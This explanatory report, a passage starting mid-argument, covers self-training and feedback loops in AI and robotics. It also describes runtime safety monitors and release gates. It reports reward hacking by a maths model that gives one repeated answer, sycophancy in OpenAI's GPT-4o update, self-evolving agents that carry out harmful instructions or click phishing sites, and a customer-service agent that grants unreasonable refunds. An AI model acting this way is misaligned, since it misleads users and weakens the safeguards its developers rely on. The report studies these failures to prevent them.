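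On the third and hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and so did the distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model on a small set of questions with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on them peaks.

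He and colleagues compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence and found a rise followed by a fall with nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The failures looked different, which helps with diagnosis:

- Majority voting and one measure of confidence, called self-certainty, deteriorated slowly.
- A reward for the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers the product.
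- Rewards for low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because a repeated word is easy to predict.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found failures during long training in every model it tested except one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed after about 200 steps when its own confidence was the reward.

### Why more votes do not help

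Collecting more answers can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. With 11 votes, the majority is right about 25% of the time. With 101 votes, it is right only about 2% of the time, because the model's more frequent answer, which is wrong here, wins more reliably in a larger sample.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates error due to random variation in the sampled votes from error due to a model favoring a wrong answer. The first shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. The second remains however many votes there are, and engineers generally can't detect it without outside information. The paper's method makes smaller changes to the model when the vote is close, so it helps with random variation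 but not when a large majority of votes go to a wrong answer.

A close vote is still a useful warning, since *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that accuracy drops sharply when few of the answers agree. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions where the majority answer was wrong rose steeply on harder tests, so self-assigned rewards are least reliable on the problems where a model has most to learn.

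Wilson and colleagues suggest why majority voting works. In the models they measured, the wrong majority answers had little in common, so their effects on the shared parameters mostly cancelled. A question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and correct labels on other questions could fix answers whose own labels were wrong. Of 66 hard test problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a correct one after 20 steps of training on other problems.

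But training on true labels still worked better. On a test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Over nine steps, the errors also built up slightly faster than purely random errors would have. These results fit the pattern of early gains and later collapse, although Wilson and colleagues did not follow the training far enough to show whether a collapse followed.

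The number of training problems also affects the risk. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which the majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct but agreement was still rising, so agreement alone would not have revealed that every training label was wrong. The model nevertheless improved on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model's answers to those problems without altering its general behaviour much.

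### Adding outside information

Adding true labels to a few well-chosen examples can help. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ways of choosing which examples to label and found that the best one substantially reduced collapse. However, every method chose only among examples whose majority answer was already known to be wrong. A builder would not know which majority answers were wrong, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

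*Tool Verification* uses an outside tool to check answers and gives more weight to those that pass, so a popular but false answer can lose the vote. Such a check works well if confirming an answer is easier than finding it. In a test by He and colleagues, a model combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked its own arithmetic. The accuracy of its checks fell around step 200, when the model began to exploit their weaknesses, but then recovered, and the model kept improving. The same model solved the puzzles and checked the answers, so the advantage came from checking being easier than solving rather than from a separate judge.

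Most of these experiments used maths problems and language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the number of steps before a collapse will differ elsewhere. Robot tasks also have fewer easy, exact checks than maths problems, whose answers a calculator can verify. Where a robot does have such a check, such as a scale or a door sensor, engineers can use it to audit a learned judge, even if it covers only some of the tasks.

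### Reward hacking

The cup robot and the maths model that repeated one answer both scored highly without doing the job. This is called reward hacking, where training finds behaviour that raises the reward without producing the result the designers wanted. Reward hacking makes a flawed signal more dangerous for training than for measurement. A detector's rare mistake does little harm in a report on last week's work, but a policy trained against that detector will trigger the mistake more often if doing so raises its reward.

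Human feedback can have the same effect. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

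The combined reward can come to favor flattery without anyone choosing it. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher combined score as long as user ratings have less than a third of the total weight. Now suppose two changes each raise that weight from 20% to 30% when tested alone. The candid answer stays ahead in both tests, but together the changes could raise the weight to 40% and put the flattering answer ahead.

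Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users. The results generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both. The expert testers' judgement was more independent but harder to quantify.

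By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized a problem with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The company later said it would treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the user trials looked good. This account is the company's own early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed to the problem.

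### Loss of safety in agents that train themselves

An outcome signal can also be accurate but leave out something important. If it records only whether an agent finished a task, it doesn't reward refusing harmful tasks, so training on it can weaken the agent's habit of refusing them.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens to safety when AI agents improve themselves. One of the agents, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen. It identifies its recent failures, creates practice tasks that target them, and updates its parameters.

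After this self-training, SEAgent was less safe in most risk categories in RiOSWorld, a set of risky computer tasks. It carried out some harmful instructions that the original agent had explicitly refused, and it clicked on phishing websites that the original had avoided.

All the other self-trained models in the study became less safe, although they had used different methods and their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's change as catastrophic forgetting, like the loss of old skills in a robot fleet. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether self-training reduces safety more than the same amount of training on data from people.

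Agents can become less safe without any change to their parameters. A coding agent called SE-Agent stored lessons from its earlier work in memory. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had those lessons, and 54.4% when it could use them. Telling it to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9%.

Memory can also change behaviour abruptly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent remained stable for about 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply. The outcome signal, a human-style rating, measured the customer's satisfaction but not the cost to the company.

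Repairing a self-trained model proved difficult. When Shao and colleagues gave one additional safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Prevention may be easier, because safety declined gradually throughout 200 steps of self-training in the two models they tested every ten steps. A developer who ran a fixed set of safety tests at each of those points could have stopped early, but would have had no reason to stop based on the task score alone.

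## Testing whether the system's actions distort its data

A robot's records can mislead even if every label is correct, for two reasons. First, the robot records results only for the actions it chose. The car that never braked hard enough to measure its maximum braking is an extreme case of this selective observation. Second, the robot's actions can change the people and things it measures, so its data partly reflect its own influence.

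### Two districts with equal crime

Some police departments use software to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next prediction. A company would create the same loop if it sent inspection drones mainly to bridges where earlier flights had found cracks.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in district A, and each black ball for one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

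Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and each starts with one record. A new record then appears about every ten days. One possible run is:

| New record | Total in A | Total in B | Chance that the next visit is to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| A | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A | 4 | 2 | 67% |

After about 40 days, the officer visits A twice as often as B, although crime is equally common in both. The extra visits produce extra records in A, which seem to justify the visits. Each new record changes each area's share of the records less than the one before, so an early imbalance that arose by chance becomes permanent.

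Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of visits is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If each district starts with one record, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the visits. If A starts with six records and B with four, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct this.

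If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the department eventually sends the officer only to B, even though B has just 52% of the crime. This can take a very long time: if each area starts with ten records, B would typically get 90% of the visits only after more than 300 billion records. With rates this close, the starting counts matter far more in practice than the difference between the rates.

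Runaway feedback can develop much sooner in systems that discard old data, because a district that gets few visits also loses its existing records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, giving each record a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in runs of 1,000 days the simulation converged on sending all of them there.

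Records from outside the loop help a lot. If residents' reports have the same weight as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives the busier district about 60% of patrols. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

One correction is to drop a share of each area's crime records equal to that area's share of visits. Suppose an officer makes 900 visits to area A and 100 to area B, and finds a crime on 10% of them, giving 90 records in A and 10 in B. The department drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine in each. To avoid discarding 82 of the 100 records, it can instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of visits, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Both methods change only the software's input, so the software itself can stay the same.

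### Models that change what they predict

A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

They write D(θ) for the distribution of the data when a model with parameters θ is in use. In ordinary supervised learning, D is the same whatever the model does. Here, every release changes it, and retraining follows the rule

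θ(t+1) = the parameters with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move per unit change in θ. The loss has minimum curvature γ, and β limits how quickly its slope changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining can fail to converge.

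Suppose a robotaxi's model predicts θ, the number of cars that will cut in front of it per 100 km. The robotaxi leaves more room when θ is high, and the extra room invites more cut-ins, so the actual average is 10 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the prediction to the latest average:

θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

Here γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is between 0 and 1.

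| Retraining rounds | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 159.4 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. With ε = 1.1, it grows until it reaches some other limit, such as how much room the car can leave. In both cases, each new batch of data shows that the last prediction was too low, so every update looks justified. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by comparing successive errors, because if nothing else is changing, the error halves each round when ε is 0.5 and grows by 10% when ε is 1.1.

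Some loops have no stable model. If a navigation app predicts a jam, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but if the app predicts a clear road, they all take it and cause a jam. Retraining keeps alternating between the two predictions. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures, where the system picks a model at random each time. Suppose drivers avoid the road whenever the app predicts at least a 50% chance of a jam. An app that chose at random between predictions of 49% and 50% would cause a jam half the time, and no single prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data.

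### Why stable need not mean best

In the cut-in example, the stable model is also the most accurate, but the company cares about more than accuracy. The model correctly predicts 20 cut-ins, while a car that did not respond to the prediction would have only 10.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to a robotaxi that predicts whether pedestrians will step into the road. Suppose a pedestrian at a marked crossing steps out with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, where θ is the model's parameter, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Away from crossings, pedestrians step out with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 − θ.

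The stable value is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts that 75% of people at the crossing will step out, and 75% do. Its average squared error is 0.1875. With θ = 0.33, the model predicts 83% but only 77% step out, so it looks badly calibrated. Yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the higher prediction makes people's behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict. Retraining would never settle at θ = 0.33, because it would move the prediction from 83% back towards 75%.

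Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss, stable and optimal models are close to each other when ε is small. But they assume that the same model always produces the same data. Road users remember, so a model released a second time may meet people who have already learned how it drives.

### How road users respond to robotaxis

When one of Waymo's early cars and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other go first, according to Katherine Bindley of The Wall Street Journal, interviewed in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). Other drivers could learn to expect this. The company has since made its cars "confidently assertive", explaining that overly passive cars can disrupt traffic.

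In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that drivers take advantage of such caution. Using recordings made by Waymo's cars, they compared 706 cases of a driver cutting in front of the Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars. At similar speeds, the difference was still about 1.7 metres.

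This is consistent with drivers expecting the Waymo to give way, but it doesn't show that they do. Gaps of under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%). Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that these cut-ins may be possible because the Waymo leaves more room. The paper is inconsistent about whether the cars cutting in were usually faster or slower than the Waymo. The data set dates from 2021 or earlier, so the figures may not describe today's more assertive cars.

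Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that autonomous cars leave at least two metres more room where a driver might cut in. If extra room encourages cut-ins, as in the example above, following this recommendation could cause more of them. A company that adopted it would need to measure how drivers respond.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, reached a more optimistic result with the same data set. They used 7,636 lane changes to estimate what each driver gains by cooperating or pushing ahead, then simulated repeated encounters. In the simulations, cooperation increased over time regardless of the share of automated cars. However, they present the work mainly as a method because the data set contains inaccuracies.

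Neither study followed the same drivers over time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) did so in a simulator. Forty-five people online and ten in person each met an autonomous car 36 times on a motorway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car drove in ways meant to make them slow down. This worked at first, but by the end people were passing the car more often or anticipating its moves. The in-person drivers had practised without the car until they scored at expert level, so improved driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. This is good evidence that people adapt within a few dozen encounters, although this car drove assertively rather than cautiously.

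Evidence about pedestrians is mixed too. In the experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, people broke the rules more often in front of automated vehicles when crossing in front of them was less risky than crossing in front of human drivers. Some said they crossed "without hesitation". But in a survey for *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, pedestrians mostly said they would be more careful around automated vehicles. They may act differently once they have seen a robotaxi stop many times.

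*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews similar disagreements among studies of drivers. Some found that drivers exploit automated vehicles, one found that only moderate and aggressive drivers do, and another attributed the response to how much drivers trust the technology. A builder therefore can't rely on the literature for even the direction of the effect, let alone a value for ε.

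### Feedback with frozen parameters

A frozen model can also drift, because its earlier actions can change its later inputs. This happens to language-model agents that store their past work and look it up before new tasks.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested AgentDriver, which plans a car's path after looking up the most similar situation in its memory. They counted a plan as successful if it stayed within an average of 2.5 metres of the path actually driven. They also tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and varied which new runs each agent stored:

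| New runs added to memory | Driving success | Hospital accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| All | 32.5% | 13.0% |
| Those that a language model approved | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| Those that matched the correct answer | 50.9% | 38.9% |

The agents tended to copy a stored run most closely when the new situation resembled the old one. A bad plan in memory therefore led to more bad plans, which also went into memory. Storing runs that a language model approved was enough to help the hospital agent, but the driving agent would have done better storing nothing new. The driving test used recordings, so the plans could not affect traffic and the feedback ran only through memory. In a real car, the feedback could also run through traffic.

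*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which an agent follows a faulty stored rule, records what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. The error can therefore return even after an engineer deletes the original rule.

One way to keep errors in stored rules from passing into later ones is to store only runs and outcomes, write fresh guidance for each task and discard it afterwards. On a set of simulated household tasks, an agent using the Llama-4-Scout model succeeded 54.7% of the time with this method, compared with 41.6% when it reused stored runs and 42.7% when it reused stored rules. The method did not perform best in every comparison. It also chose how to use past runs according to what had worked before, so the gains may not come only from discarding the rules. Old runs can still carry an error forward, and the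 evidence that errors pass from earlier rules to later ones is correlational.

A loop can also settle without becoming correct. In an example from *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics* (Wu, Yu and Yin, 2026), a language model repeatedly revised an abstract. According to a curve fitted to the revisions, the changes shrank by about 60% each round towards a small, constant level. Wu and colleagues argue that such a loop needs outside information to move beyond the point where it has settled.

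Engineers can test whether memory is causing a change by giving the agent the same tasks with an empty memory. When Shao and colleagues did this in one of their safety tests, none of the models gave an unsafe response.

### Logging probabilities and randomising a small share

Tests for distortion start with a log of the system's decisions. For each decision, the system should record the observation, the action, the policy version and the probability of choosing that action. It must record the probability when it makes the decision, because a later version of the policy may give a different one.

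The probability has to describe the action the robot carried out. If a policy chooses to steer around a pedestrian 90% of the time, but a runtime limit replaces half of those choices with a stop, the probability of steering is 45%.

Many policies always take the action with the highest score, which gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. Engineers can have such a system choose at random in a small share of its decisions. Suppose a delivery robot always stops for pedestrians, and its engineers change it to choose between stopping and steering around them with equal probability in 2% of encounters. In 10,000 encounters, it will steer about 100 times. If steering works 80% of the time, the estimate of its success rate will have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

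The random choices keep the fleet's data varied enough to learn from, as persistent excitation does for an adaptive controller. They also provide a test set that the policy has not shaped, as long as nobody trains on it.

### Holding part of the fleet on the old model

Randomising actions shows what happens in a single encounter, but not how people will behave after months of encounters with the new policy. To measure that, a company can keep part of its fleet on the old policy and compare it with the rest over the same period.

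Randomly assigning individual cars to the old or new model works well if each car affects only its own data. It works poorly if road users learn from the cars' behaviour but can't tell which model is driving. A driver who has discovered that cars with the new model give way will also cut in front of those with the old one. The two groups would then look similar even if the new model had changed how road users behave across the city. A company should instead assign whole cities or separate districts, preferably several to each model.

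Suppose cut-ins rise from 12 to 18 per 100 km in cities with the new model, and from 12 to 14 in cities with the old one. Weather, holidays or other shared causes could explain a rise of two, which leaves a rise of four to attribute to the new model. If the new model predicts eight more cut-ins per 100 km than the old one, the sensitivity ε is about 4/8 = 0.5, and retraining should settle.

The company can also run the old model on recordings from both groups of cities. If its predictions were equally accurate for both groups before the release but are now worse for the cities with the new model, the new model's driving has probably changed the data. A change that affected all the cities would have made the predictions worse in both groups.

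Wu and colleagues use a similar control in their experiments on code repair and other tasks. They compare a system that receives outside information with one that continues without it for the same number of rounds, because extra rounds alone might improve the results.

The comparison needs to last long enough for people to adapt, which may take longer than it did in the simulator because most drivers meet a robotaxi less often than the participants did. But a company should not withhold a safety fix to preserve a comparison group. For example, once Waymo had a fix for its school-bus fault, leaving the old software in some cities would have put children at risk.

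### Reweighting the log

With the probabilities recorded, engineers can correct for selective observation by giving each result a weight of one divided by the probability of its action. This is inverse-probability weighting, the same principle as the correction for police records. For n encounters, the estimated success rate of always taking action a is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/p over every encounter where the robot took action a and succeeded

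where p is the recorded probability of that action.

Suppose a delivery robot meets 500 pedestrians on wide pavements and 500 on narrow ones. It steers round them with probability 0.9 on wide pavements and 0.1 on narrow ones, and otherwise stops. An encounter succeeds if the robot and the pedestrian get past each other within ten seconds.

| Pavement | Action | Probability | Encounters | Successes | Weighted successes |
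|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Steer | 0.9 | 450 | 405 | 450 |
| Narrow | Steer | 0.1 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Wide | Stop | 0.1 | 50 | 40 | 400 |
| Narrow | Stop | 0.9 | 450 | 360 | 400 |

In the raw log, steering succeeded in 425 of 500 encounters (85%) and stopping in 400 of 500 (80%), so steering looks better. After weighting, steering scores 650 out of 1,000 (65%) and stopping 800 out of 1,000 (80%). Steering looked better in the raw log because the robot mostly tried it where there was plenty of room. An engineer who read only the raw totals might release a policy that always steers, which would succeed only 65% of the time.

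Rare actions make the estimate less precise. The 65% estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If the robot steered on narrow pavements only 1% of the time, about five encounters would represent all 500, and the standard error would rise to about 14 points. If it never steered there, weighting could not help because there would be no results to weight.

Weighting also assumes that pedestrians would respond the same way under the new policy. If they would learn to walk straight at a robot that always steers, that change can't appear in the weighted log, and the company needs to compare cities.

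### When random exploration is too dangerous

Engineers should randomise only between actions they would accept as the robot's normal behaviour in that situation. For example, a delivery robot can choose randomly between two safe routes, or between waiting two and three seconds before moving off, but it should not squeeze past a child as a test.

Randomising even a small share of actions can cause harm in a large fleet. Suppose a manoeuvre injures someone once in 10,000 attempts, and the fleet has a million opportunities a month to use it. Trying it in a random 1% of them would injure one person a month on average. The people at risk would be bystanders who had not agreed to take part.

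For such actions, engineers can use a closed track, a simulator or records of emergencies that already required the action. They should also log the situations where they have switched random choices off. If an action then has zero probability, engineers can't estimate its results from the fleet's ordinary driving, and any claim about it has to rest on the track, simulator or emergency data.

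## Limiting actions and approving updates

A robot that learns from its own results will sometimes learn something wrong, however carefully engineers check its data. A runtime limit can block the resulting action while the robot is working, and a release gate can stop the faulty model from reaching the robot. The limit covers only the dangers its designers could define, such as hitting a wall, so the gate has to cover the rest.

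### A complex controller, a simple one and a switch

The Simplex architecture combines an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a large neural network, with a simple backup controller that engineers trust. A monitor decides which of them drives the machine. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next cycle.
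3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s, the policy's command is to hold that speed, and the backup can brake at 8 m/s². The car needs 25 metres to stop and covers 2 metres in each 100 ms cycle. At 28 metres from the wall, the monitor allows the command, because the car will still have 26 metres left after the next cycle. At 26 metres, it blocks the command, and the backup stops the car one metre short of the wall. If the monitor allowed the command for one more cycle, the car would hit the wall at 4 m/s.

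Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest. It doesn't have to judge whether a command is good, which may be impossible when the controller is complex. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal controller is sophisticated new software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

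Sha lists three properties engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller always runs on time, and it works despite every fault the designers planned for. To meet the first requirement, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) puts the learned software and the safety software in separate domains on one chip, with a supervising program that isolates the two.

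A backup also has to bring the machine to a state it can maintain. A car can stop, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle clear of obstacles. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that simulate the backup's planned manoeuvre in every cycle. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine follows the last one that passed the check. Because the monitor checks each plan, the backup itself can be an unverified program.

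This arrangement suits a learning system because the proof of safety does not depend on the advanced controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to repeat the verification when that controller changes. Simplex was originally designed for upgrades. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running, and demonstrates it on equipment for making semiconductors.

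### An F-16 that recovered itself

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The "advanced controller" here was a person, and the system worked without information about why he had stopped flying.

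Hobbs and colleagues report that the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground.

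A self-driving car has the same problem with false alarms. If its limit makes it brake hard for a plastic bag, the car behind may hit it, and the company will be under pressure to loosen the limit. Switching rapidly between controllers can also wear out machinery and alarm passengers. Some designs therefore keep the backup controller in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a clear path ahead.

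### Slowing down before the wall

A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h of the machine's state that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The machine stays safe if its commands always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = k × h, with k a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For h to qualify as a control barrier function, the machine must have at least one available command that satisfies the inequality in every state.

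A filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. It minimises (u − u_policy)² over the commands u that satisfy the inequality, so it leaves a safe proposal unchanged.

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling straight towards a wall and can change its speed u instantly. Let h be its distance d from the wall in metres. The distance shrinks at speed u, so dh/dt = −u, and the inequality becomes

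u ≤ k × d

With k = 1 per second and a policy that always asks for 1.5 m/s, the filter gives these speeds:

| Distance to wall | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 3.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |

From 1.5 metres onwards, the remaining distance shrinks by about 63% each second and never reaches zero.

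A larger k lets the robot keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking. With k = 10, the filter would not act until the robot was 15 centimetres from the wall. A real robot that brakes at 0.5g needs 23 centimetres to stop from this speed, so it would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s. The error comes from assuming that the robot can change speed instantly.

To correct this, engineers can subtract the stopping distance, which gives h = d − v²/(2a) for speed v and maximum braking a. The command is now the acceleration u, and the inequality works out as

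u ≤ a × (k × h/v − 1)

At 1.5 m/s and half a metre from the wall, h is 0.27 metres. With k = 5 and a = 4.9 m/s², the filter requires braking of about 0.5 m/s². It requires the full 4.9 m/s² only if h falls to zero.

Ames and colleagues also show that the inequality brings a machine back if noise or a modelling error pushes it over the boundary. To keep the simple robot above at least half a metre from the wall, engineers can set h = d − 0.5. At 0.4 metres, with k = 1, the filter then makes it reverse at 0.1 m/s.

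### What a limit assumes about sensors and brakes

These guarantees hold for a mathematical model of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees become invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. If ice halves the car's braking, a backup that starts braking 26 metres from the wall will not stop in time. If the brakes work but the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 metres, the car will hit the wall at 4 m/s.

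Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst plausible case. If braking might be as weak as 6 m/s² and the distance reading might be 2 metres too high, the car needs 35 metres instead of 25. The guarantee then covers more conditions, but the limit takes effect earlier and more often. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to machines whose dynamics differ from the model.

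Unlike a wall, a pedestrian can move, so the designer has to assume a top speed and perhaps a direction. If the limit allows for a pedestrian sprinting into the road at any moment, the car can hardly drive along a busy street, but a milder assumption leaves some collisions possible.

The backup action can itself be wrong. Pulling over is often a safe response to trouble, but it was the wrong one for the San Francisco robotaxi that Yang and colleagues describe. If the F-16 system's navigation unit failed, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so it checks its supporting systems and does not act if one has failed. A limit that uses the driving model's own perception, as Waymo's validation layer may partly do, is harder to protect in this way.

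Learning can also weaken a limit. If the limit uses a braking estimate that the car updates from experience, an error in the learned estimate will change the limit. One precaution is to let new data tighten the limit immediately, for example when the road turns icy, but loosen it only through a release gate.

### Policies that rely on the limit

Training a policy with the limit on prevents dangerous exploration, but the policy may never learn to be safe without it. The delivery robot that always commands 1.5 m/s gets the same reward as one that slows down by itself, because both move the same way after filtering, so training doesn't teach the first robot to brake. If the filter later fails, or an engineer replaces it with a looser one, that robot will drive into the wall.

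Some designers intend this reliance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies learn to cooperate with a filter by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. The method depends on using the same filter in training and deployment. *FAITH* (October 2026) found that performance fell when researchers stopped training the policy through the filter, because the policy did not adapt to it. Safety also fell slightly.

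*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the training algorithm can treat the safety filter as part of the environment without reducing the performance the policy eventually reaches. But the result requires the same filter at runtime, and it doesn't show that the policy would be safe without it.

Engineers can make the policy less dependent on the filter by penalising the difference between the action it proposed and the one the filter allowed, as in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024). If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s and the filter allows 0.5, the policy's reward falls in proportion to the gap. This encourages the policy to slow the robot down without the filter's correction.

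A tester can find out how much a policy relies on its limit by turning the limit off in a simulator and counting the collisions. On the road, the company can track the limit's interventions per thousand miles for each model version. A sudden rise after an update suggests that the new policy is worse. A fall is harder to interpret, because the policy may have improved or the limit may have stopped detecting something. Engineers should test and release the policy and its limit together.

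### What a release gate needs to record and test

An updated model also needs a record of how it was made, which should identify the training data, the code and settings, the model that training started from, the simulator version and the test results. Engineers keep each training set as a fixed snapshot with a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters a single entry.

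Suppose a mechanic discovers in June that a wheel sensor gave false readings from 3 to 9 May. If the training data is versioned, engineers can list every model trained on those readings, remove the readings from the data and retrain the models, instead of guessing which ones were affected.

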